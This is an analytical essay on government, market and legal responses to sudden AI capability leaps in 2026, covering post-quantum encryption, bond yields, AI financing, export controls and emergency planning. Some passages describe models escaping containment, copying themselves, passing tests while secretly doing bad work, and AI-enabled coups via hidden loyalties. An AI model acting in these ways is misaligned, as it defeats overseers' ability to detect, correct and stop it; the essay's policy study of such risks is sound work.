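In June Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. Its deadlines, listed in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), are much later than the ones companies set in December.

| Change | Deadline | Longest time from 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome rejects certificates from authorities using P-256 | 15 March 2027 | 15 weeks |
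| Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems | First half of 2027 | 7 months |
| Most important systems use new methods to agree on keys | 2030 | 4 years |
| The same systems use new signatures | 2031 | 5 years |
| Federal agencies finish | 2035 | 9 years |

At the current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about 10,000-fold in four years. No trend is reliable over four years, and the ability to do longer tasks doesn't translate directly into mathematical discoveries. But the June deadlines took into account how slowly quantum computers are being built, and AI is improving much faster than that.

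The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for judging whether a migration is fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years until a system has changed its encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old kind. The data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital that must keep records secret for 20 years and takes four years to replace its encryption is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for 24 years. The records are at risk even if the hospital changes its systems long before the break, because a spy may already have copied them. Signatures usually have no secrecy period to add, since a forger has to break the system before the victim stops accepting it. This is probably why the order sets the deadline for keys a year earlier than the one for signatures.

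AI research has made *z* shorter, or at least much less certain. A pause might lengthen it a little, but only at the labs that comply. Governments and companies have far more influence over *y*, and the fastest known reduction came from a private company. Google can force certificate authorities to change in 15 weeks because so many people use Chrome, which will show a full-page warning on sites that don't comply. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an affected authority, according to Hurst, but nearly all of these will expire before the deadline, so most website owners will get a replacement without noticing.

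Most migrations will be harder because they require new mathematics, not just larger keys of a familiar kind. No company has as much influence over power stations, medical devices or military radios as Google has over the web through Chrome. The NSA can set requirements for national security systems, where new equipment generally has to meet its post-quantum standards from 1 January 2027, but it could only advise everyone else.

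If a rival lab needed six months to repeat Anthropic's October result, it would succeed by April 2027. That would be after Chrome's deadline, but possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished moving their own systems, and years before most agencies had. A practical attack might still need more computing power than a Chinese lab could spare. That would give defenders some time, though later improvements to the method could reduce the computing power needed.

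### Doubts about the replacements

The new standards may not stay safe from AI either. Several of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and Anthropic's November papers described a theoretical advance against lattice-based encryption. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type that NIST's main standards use. Some security experts thought Anthropic was overstating the work's importance, and independent cryptographers at first considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA left its recommendations on lattices unchanged. The labs say the secret weaknesses are unrelated.

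The papers are a reason not to treat this migration as the last, even if the critics are right about the danger today. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that AI might find more vulnerabilities in future encryption or new ways to strengthen it (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). For this reason, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness should be judged by "agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. A company could also combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both, though this would slow connections somewhat.

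NIST spent eight years choosing and testing the replacements before AI made the work urgent. If it had waited for proof that the old systems were failing, the NSA would have had no finished standards to recommend when it issued its warning in December. Few other dangerous capabilities have a remedy this far advanced. For example, a government that learned privately that a model could design a new pathogen would probably still have to develop a vaccine.

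## Investors, markets and the money behind AI

The labs told officials about the encryption discoveries months before the public heard of them. Most investors don't get these briefings, but they can respond to news faster than any government because they only have to buy or sell. Their trades might show whether a leap is coming. Investors also fund the next generation of models, so their reaction affects whether a lab can afford to slow down.

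### Interest rates as a forecast

In early 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect very powerful AI. Shares might rise if investors expect AI to make everyone rich, but they should fall if investors expect it to kill everyone. Interest rates should rise in both cases, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer or dead in ten years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

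The argument concerns the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. It is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and his co-authors mostly consider growth of 30%, which gives 31%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds another point.

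The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). With the same *ρ* and *γ*, a yield at this level is consistent with growth of just under 2% a year and no risk of extinction.

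Economists disagree about *γ*, but changing it doesn't alter the conclusion much. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a usual range that corresponds to values of *γ* between 0.5 and 5. At those values, the current yield implies growth of 3.9% and 0.4% respectively. The economists' first essay also fitted a line to past interest rates and growth. Extending that line to the current yield gives growth of about 4% a year, which would be a strong boom but not a new industrial revolution.

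Halperin drew a similar conclusion in March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He said investors did not seem to expect the changes that people in San Francisco were predicting for the next five or ten years.

### What a small chance would look like

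Investors may think a transformation is possible without being sure of it, and interest rates respond weakly to small probabilities. Suppose that growth is 2% a year for five years, and then either stays there or jumps to 30% for the next five. If *p* is the probability of the jump, the formula for the ten-year real rate (with the same *ρ* and *γ*) becomes

*r* = 0.03 − 0.1 ln[1 − *p*(1 − e^(−1.4))].

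| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 10% chance adds only 0.8 points. Savings are most useful if growth stays slow, so people give that possibility extra weight when they decide how much to save.

The ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and has since risen by about 1.35 percentage points. If the prospect of such a jump explained the whole rise, its probability would be about 17%. The true figure is probably lower, because the yield has risen for other reasons too. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of a transformation within ten years, but they can't show that investors think it impossible.

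### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Growth can also mean better products. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that if a dollar will buy much better things later, people should save more now, and interest rates should fall. Someone who expected a cure for ageing in 2035 would have good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link would also break if people cared only about how their consumption compared with other people's.

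Neither exception affects the argument about extinction, but critics doubt that argument too, because people who fear the end of the world may plan only for the futures in which they survive. The best evidence against this objection comes from personal health. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a doctor's diagnosis is much more convincing than a disputed forecast about AI, so investors might well react less.

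The effect on interest rates also depends on who gains from AI. Chow and colleagues argued that even if only a few people became rich, their saving decisions would influence rates the most because of their wealth. Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a different result in a model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the people who buy safe bonds own few risky assets and expect AI to make their work less valuable. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found strong upward pressure on rates, using a model in which households compete for wealth before AI arrives. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

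Past model releases suggest that interest rates would fall after a sudden leap in AI capability. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US bond yields around 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

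If the simplest economic model is right, each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Both would be odd reactions to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. One is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they put some of the gains into safe bonds. Another is that growth makes US government debt safer, but the cost of insuring that debt hardly changed around the releases.

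Thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, yet real yields are higher now than in 2022, so either the falls fade or something else outweighs them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) offers a partial answer, finding that yields rise after the release of models with downloadable weights.

The recent rise in yields is also hard to interpret. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September came from the real rate, not expected inflation. That fits the theory, but AI companies have also been borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can push up rates even if nobody expects a transformation.

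If investors are wrong, anyone who recognizes the mistake could profit by betting on higher interest rates. Chow and his co-authors estimated that at least $1 trillion could be made in US government bonds alone. However, the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree in time, and the winnings would arrive when money is least useful, because people would either be rich already or be about to die. These prices could therefore stay wrong for a long time.

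Interest rates are a poor way for governments to detect an AI emergency. Even if the theory is right, rates reflect expected growth and the risk of extinction. A model that could break into banks, as Claude Mythos might, could be an emergency without changing either very much.

### What share prices did after surprises

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, lost 17% of its market value, or about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models were cheap to train, labs would need fewer chips. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, so the fear looked mistaken, at least for a time. The fall reflected expectations of lower sales at Nvidia, and had little to do with China's military position or with anybody losing control of AI.

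The next shock hit companies that AI might replace. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal, sales and financial work. On 3 February software and data companies lost roughly $285 billion in market value. Later that month the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Shares fell again, and some people blamed the memo, though the Mercatus Center interview treats the link as plausible rather than proven. Halperin doubted the memo's economics because the income from AI's output has to go to someone. In the February falls, investors were pricing in a transfer of profits from software companies to their AI competitors.

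Investors heard about Mythos before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, Fortune reported on a leaked draft, and the next day shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell by about 6 or 7%. Investors apparently feared that AI would replace the companies' products. When Anthropic announced Mythos twelve days after the leak, both companies were among its launch partners. The wider market rose the day after the announcement, helped by a ceasefire with Iran. While Bessent and Powell worried about the banking system, investors had mostly priced in a threat to security software companies.

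Threats to the AI boom itself caused larger falls. AI shares fell in September after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the fall in the broader S&P 500 at 4.4% and noted that voters had backed limits on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, also mentioned expected regulation and congressional oversight.

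By 25 November the Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20% below its record. AI was only part of the reason. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) also cited new tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates.

In each of these episodes, investors reacted within about a week of the news. They quickly worked out which companies would lose money, but officials could learn little from their selling about dangers to everyone else. A company's share price reflects harm only to the extent that the company will have to pay for it. If an AI attack on hospitals did far more harm to patients than the lab that built the model had to pay for, the lab's share price would leave out most of the damage.

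### The scale of the money

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Reports in September gave a figure of $70 billion because they counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned, so it needs outside money even to continue as it is.

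Spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. That would be about $800 billion in an economy of about $32 trillion. Much of the money comes from the largest cloud companies, which also borrow. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

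Bonds are only part of what these companies might have to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports a total of slightly more than $4 trillion once leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans are included. Some of the guarantees may never have to be paid, but they are most likely to fall due in a crash, all at once.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the lab's customers disappear, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a buyer. The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one area more likely to spread. It adds that demand for money to invest in AI may be raising real interest rates around the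 world, which would make other borrowers' debts more expensive.

Eichengreen (2026), in *After the AI bubble bursts*, is especially concerned about private debt, where outsiders can find out little about who has lent what, and regulators have not made the information easy to get. Similarly, few people knew before the 2008 crisis which institutions would bear the losses on mortgages.

### Why a pause would be expensive

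The cost of a pause depends on what stops. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 billion at 7% to build data centres whose chips last five years. Leaving the data centres idle for 90 days would waste about $5 billion of the chips' working life and $1.7 billion in interest. But under Amodei's plan, which delays only the use of a new model for research, the company could keep serving customers with existing models and lose far less. A ban on new data centres would do more financial damage, because companies have already promised to buy chips, power and buildings. This helps explain why investors reacted so badly to the elections.

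Share prices add to the pressure. If a company's profits all arrived a year late and investors discounted them at 10% a year, its value would fall by about 9%, or $91 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. If debt financed half of its value, shareholders would lose about 18%. Those losses would be painful, but the Nasdaq 100 fell further in the autumn and the companies survived.

That calculation assumes that competitors wait too. A lab that stopped alone could lose its customers for good, along with the staff and investors it would need to catch up. Martin calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. In September both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which shows that an executive can sometimes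 put off financial pressure. By late November Anthropic had listed, and its shares were trading below their initial price. Its managers can now see in the share price each day how investors react to anything they say about slowing down.

Martin concludes that competing incentives make restraint unlikely. The evidence from 2026 supports this conclusion when one company would have to slow down voluntarily. The support is weaker when a government makes all companies slow down, because a shared delay harms each company much less than falling behind.

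### When investors might demand safety

Some investors have good reason to want caution, especially lenders, who earn the same interest however successful a model is but can lose the whole loan if an accident ruins the borrower. After OpenAI's break-out and the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models, a careful lender would want to know how well a lab contains its models and what would happen to its revenue if the government shut one down. Lenders could write conditions on both into their loans, and insurers could refuse to cover labs that fail an outside test.

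Lenders can also slow the AI industry without intending to make it safer. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, reached a record on 5 November, according to Reuters. Higher borrowing costs limit how many chips a company can buy, but they don't give anyone a way to correct or stop a model. A struggling company might even release a model early because of them.

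Pension funds and other large investors own shares in nearly every industry, so harm to banks or hospitals hurts them too. A fund with 10% of its money in AI companies, for example, should oppose a hasty release that would raise the value of those companies by 5% but has a 2% chance of causing an accident that cuts the value of everything else by 40%. The fund would gain 0.5% from its AI shares and lose 0.72% on average from the rest. If AI companies made up a third of its holdings, it should support the release, because it would gain about 1.7% and lose about 0.5% on average. As AI companies become more valuable and make up more of their holdings, even widely invested funds have less reason to restrain them.

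Investors as a group have shown little sign so far of rewarding caution. AI shares fell when the labs' leaders proposed slowing down. One reason may be that investors saw the cost of a slowdown immediately, whereas the accidents it might prevent are uncertain and would partly hurt other people. Liability would change this calculation. If OpenAI loses the class action over the attack on Hugging Face, lenders and shareholders will have a specific loss to worry about.

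### Political spending and the antitrust suit

AI companies and their investors also try to influence regulation, but they disagree about how strict it should be. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It favours light federal rules over differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

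These sums are small compared with what is at stake. If a law would cost the industry $10 billion, spending $125 million to stop it would be worthwhile even if that cut its chance of passing by only 1.3 percentage points. But the industry's donors didn't get the result they wanted in November, perhaps because advertising could not easily remove voters' worries about AI. The fall in share prices two days later suggests that investors doubted the spending had protected them.

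Antitrust law is another obstacle to slowing AI development. On 18 September, days after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). When competitors agree to produce less, customers may pay more or get worse products.

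The suit looks weak if the leaders only made similar public statements. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and competitors are generally allowed to ask a government together for new rules. A private contract between the labs to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that it had to restrict competition on price to protect public safety. A court might treat AI safety differently, but few company lawyers would want to test this.

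Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said such work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell labs which information they may share, such as test results and accident reports. It would not protect them from private lawsuits if they agreed on a release schedule. A legal requirement to wait would solve that problem, because each lab would be obeying the government rather than following a deal with its competitors.

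### Rescue, restrain or defer

In November 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, reasoning that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good argument about a single lab, since a new owner could run its data centres and models after a bankruptcy. A bank is harder to replace because its customers need their money the same day.

The case against a government rescue is weaker if several AI companies fail together. Commitments of up to $4 trillion are spread across lenders and suppliers, so a general crash could endanger institutions that a government would feel obliged to save. The Federal Reserve would then probably lend to banks and support bond markets, as it did in 2008 and 2020, even if it let the shareholders of AI companies lose everything. If the US government borrowed $500 billion for a rescue, it would pay about $25 billion a year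 in interest at the current ten-year yield of 5.07%.

A lab with an important role in national security might get more direct help. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, so officials could decide they can't let a supplier close suddenly. The government set a precedent for this kind of intervention in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Contracts or share purchases would look less like a bailout than a loan to a failing company would, though the effect could be similar.

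The US government has been willing to restrain individual companies. It suspended two of Anthropic's models and excluded the company from military work, although Anthropic was one of the most valuable AI companies in the world. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a lab from such measures. But both measures left Anthropic's competitors free to serve its customers, so they put little of the wider economy at risk.

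Slowing the whole industry would be a much harder decision. If spending on AI really accounts for 2.5% of GDP, halving it would directly remove more than 1% of GDP, though lower chip imports would offset some of that loss. Voters' savings would also lose value. Officials are therefore most likely to defer to the industry during a boom, when companies are developing new capabilities fastest, unless an accident makes the danger obvious.

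A crash would give governments more bargaining power. Companies that needed public money could hardly refuse inspections, limits on dangerous training or a government seat on the board, and governments would have less of a boom to protect. Waiting for a crash would be risky, though, because a lab running out of cash might lay off the people who test its models before it sold any chips. The government could then gain authority over systems that the company had become less able to control.

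## What the responses mean for the control of advanced AI

A government that rescues a lab, or intimidates one into complying, gains control over the company but not necessarily technical control over its models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours of a letter from the US Commerce Department. A month later OpenAI failed to contain its models, although it had full authority over the computers they ran on.

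A state can have complete power over an AI developer without controlling the developer's models. The June letter worked because Anthropic could shut off access to every copy of the models, and the models did not resist. An order to a company would do much less about stolen weights, a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or one that passed its tests while quietly doing bad work.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides a government's part in an emergency into three steps: detecting the threat, passing the warning to someone senior enough to act, and responding. A fourth step is up to the developer, whose system has to stop when ordered. If each step has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all four work is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If the government's response were certain to work, that chance would rise only to about 51%.

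### Where a state can apply pressure

| Lever | What a state can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict sales by the few companies that design and make advanced chips | Chips already sold keep working for years |
| Data centres | Refuse permits, inspect sites or order a shutdown | Most also serve ordinary customers |
| Electricity | Delay a grid connection or cut off the supply | Some sites have their own generators |
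| Exports | Require a licence before foreigners get chips, weights or access to a model | Citizens can go on using the same model |
| Companies | Withhold contracts, send inspectors, give orders or buy the company | Foreign labs and stolen weights are out of reach |

Only a few governments can use the strongest of these controls. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and American companies design most of the chips. Chip controls are powerful over several years, but they would do little within weeks because a lab in the middle of a leap already has its chips, and better algorithms would let it do more with them. In a sudden emergency, a state would have to act on data centres and companies.

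### What American law allows

The United States has no law written to stop a dangerous AI model. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that thorough oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. They thought the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the law on export controls could provide some of that oversight until then.

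The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes its main powers:

- The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it does routinely.
- It can make a company accept a contract.
- It can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary.

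The last power is very broad, but presidents have hardly used it since they rationed aluminium and copper in the 1950s. Congress designed all three to make companies produce things. To halt a training run, a president would have to use the act for almost the opposite purpose, perhaps by assigning the lab's computing power to other work. An order to retrain a model would be even harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the rules normally let companies refuse orders for products they don't supply. Hegseth's threat raised this problem because he might have wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards, but an order to add them would raise it too.

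The act also gives the government a weaker power to gather information, which President Biden used to make labs report their training plans and test results. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that this power would let the government demand a model for testing, since the government usually uses it to find weak points in defence supply chains.

Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date, but by mid-September the date had moved to December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Trump has said that existing laws are enough to deal with AI threats, but he could lose one of the most important of them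 if Congress misses the deadline.

One of the few permanent provisions lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors that might otherwise break antitrust law. The labs could in principle use it to agree on a slowdown without a new exemption. That would be an awkward use of the provision, which Congress wrote to help industries prepare for emergencies and expand production.

Emergency economic powers are a poorer match. They let a president block dealings involving foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, but a lab training a model in California is mostly a domestic matter. The law that grants these powers also exempts "informational materials", and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had based on it. Bullock and colleagues considered the law promising in 2024. Ball and Frazier later dismissed it as a basis for reviewing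 models, and the tariff ruling makes their view more convincing.

Export controls are the only one of the three that the government has used to shut off a model. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, by letter, without consulting the public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had done this for chips, but the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis is strongest for model weights, which can be exported. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that recent regulations point against treating such use as an export. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

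A court may eventually settle the question, because Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June. When the government later let approved organisations use Mythos 5, it also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

The larger limitation is that export law restricts access by foreigners. The June order stopped everyone from using the models only because Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were American. A lab that checked nationality could keep serving Americans, and one with an entirely American research team could keep training models. The government's most forceful action of 2026 therefore relied on a power that may not cover the internal research where a leap would begin.

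### Could a leap outrun every response?

The pessimistic case has three premises. AI can improve exponentially or faster, institutions need a more or less fixed time to act, and beyond some point nobody can undo the result. In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues, one generation of AI makes a company's research two or three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. The system surpasses the best human scientists within days or months, and by then its earlier versions have designed most of the safeguards. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was close to the first stage of this scenario.

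Even a quick procedure could be too slow if AI were improving ten times as fast as today. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order and a full written finding within 30 days. At ten times today's rate, three days would bring as much progress as a month does now, and 30 days would bring as much as ten months. A temporary order could prevent most of the progress in those 30 days, but not the progress made during the 72-hour review.

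The second premise is too strong, however. In June the government sent its order about a day after hearing Amazon's findings. A state that can cut off the computing power research needs can also slow the leap itself. But governments can't respond to a leap they don't know about. Amazon's researchers found the problem in a product that was already on sale, whereas a leap inside a lab might have no outside witnesses. The pessimists are probably right about new legislation but too gloomy about orders that officials have prepared in advance, provided somebody tells those officials in time.

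### Could force at a few points be enough?

Optimists can point out that governments act forcefully once their leaders feel threatened, as they did with the atomic bomb and with Covid-19 in March 2020. Frontier AI also depends on a few companies, chip makers and enormous data centers, and the state can find all of them. On this view, leaders will stop the danger if they see it and can reach the people causing it.

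The June order supports the claim that a state can intervene at a lab, but it gives less reason to expect the state to choose the right lab or measure. Amazon's chief executive took his company's findings to Bessent, and no independent body is known to have checked them before the government acted. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been best able to fix the fault. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government published no criteria and gave no notice, and warns that companies will try to get around rules that look arbitrary.

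Rasser would give officials more options. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and closer monitoring, and a moderate risk might mean limiting who can use the model. Officials would use temporary restrictions when a model had dangerous abilities and unreliable safeguards, and emergency orders when a threat was acute. Their use of force would be better matched to the risk, and they might use it sooner if they didn't have to choose between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

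Leaders also have to recognise the threat. Wasil and colleagues worry that a senior official might dismiss a warning about AI that does AI research, because such a system doesn't sound like a weapon. In their scenario, the system also gains powerful supporters by producing valuable discoveries. A president is less likely to shut down a model that seems to be curing diseases and helping to beat China, even if it is more dangerous than one that attacks hospitals.

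### What a security takeover would do to control

Wasil and colleagues think the US government would probably nationalise AI development after such an emergency. Critics argue that this would make the systems harder to control. They say secrecy would leave fewer people looking for faults, rivals would treat a military project as a reason to go faster, and employees who saw a problem would have fewer people they could legally tell. Wasil and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that without an agreement with China, a race could leave scientists too little time to learn how to build such systems safely.

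A takeover might reduce scrutiny less than expected, though, because the labs are already secretive. IFP notes that companies have no duty to disclose most of what outsiders would need to know about automated research. A single project would also end the competition between American labs that makes the scenario's fictional company refuse to pause. And secrecy doesn't always lead to accidents. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors under secrecy since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident.

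But naval engineers understood how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI might fail. Outside scrutiny is more valuable when insiders don't know what to look for. A secret project could keep some outside scrutiny by admitting inspectors who have clearances, report to someone other than the project's director and can stop the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already bases inspectors at civilian nuclear plants, and Wasil and colleagues suggest the same for AI companies. Without such inspectors, the state would probably know less about its AI after a government takeover, despite having more authority over it.

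### The state as the danger

Good technical control would not make a state project safe, because a system that reliably does what its operators want would also help them to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. The paper describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

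1. Leaders replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
2. Someone builds a hidden loyalty into a model, which then spreads as other institutions adopt the model or use it to build new ones.
3. A small group has sole access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend setting rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions, instead of one, access to the strongest systems.

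This is a reason to limit what a government can do with AI, but not a good reason to leave AI entirely to companies. Wasil and colleagues briefly describe a coup by a developer whose leaders decide to take power for themselves. Sceptics can argue that a plotter would need AI able to run an army or a ministry, and that courts, voters and rival agencies would have time to react if such abilities arrived gradually. That argument is much weaker after a sudden leap, because they would have less time.

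The remedies also conflict with security. Limiting access gives spies fewer chances, but it leaves fewer people who could notice or resist an abuse. One compromise is to keep the weights in a few secure places while letting Congress, the courts and independent inspectors use the same models as the executive. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) reported that the Defense Department already accounted for 70–90% of US federal AI contracts, and warned that an agency far ahead of the others in using AI could gain power over them without anyone intending it.

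### Emergency plans since 2024

Wasil and colleagues studied three emergencies: an AI that escapes control, a foreign power that steals a model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. In the second and third cases, little can be done once the weights have been stolen or released, so most of the useful work comes beforehand. The public record shows limited progress on their main recommendations.

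| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with lab employees | No announced programme, though METR has interviewed Anthropic's staff |
| An expert hotline for warnings | None announced; a bill to protect AI whistleblowers dates from May 2025 |
| Government inspectors inside labs | Amodei supports evaluators in labs, but no federal law requires them |
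| An office for AI emergencies | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and has no announced emergency role |
| Plans with agreed triggers | IFP found no agreed guidelines for a capability explosion in August |
| Regular drills | Policymakers have played RAND's games |
| A clear division of responsibilities | Clayton leads, but the reporting lines below him are still changing |

The federal government now knows less in one respect than it was due to learn under Biden's 2023 order, which required reports on training, security and large computing clusters. Wasil and colleagues considered those reports a useful first step, but Trump revoked the order. California and New York now require labs to publish safety frameworks, but these describe a company's intentions rather than the findings a report can contain.

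The most useful preparations would take little work. Wasil and colleagues propose that, in the first 48 hours after signs of an intelligence explosion, the government halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together. To do that, officials need to know whom to call at the lab and which law to cite, and a few pages written in advance could cover both.

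Ball and Frazier point out that CISA's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund can already pay to help public bodies and companies when a serious cyber incident is imminent. The fund could help a hospital repair its systems, but it gives the government no power over the model that threatens them.

### The ability to halt

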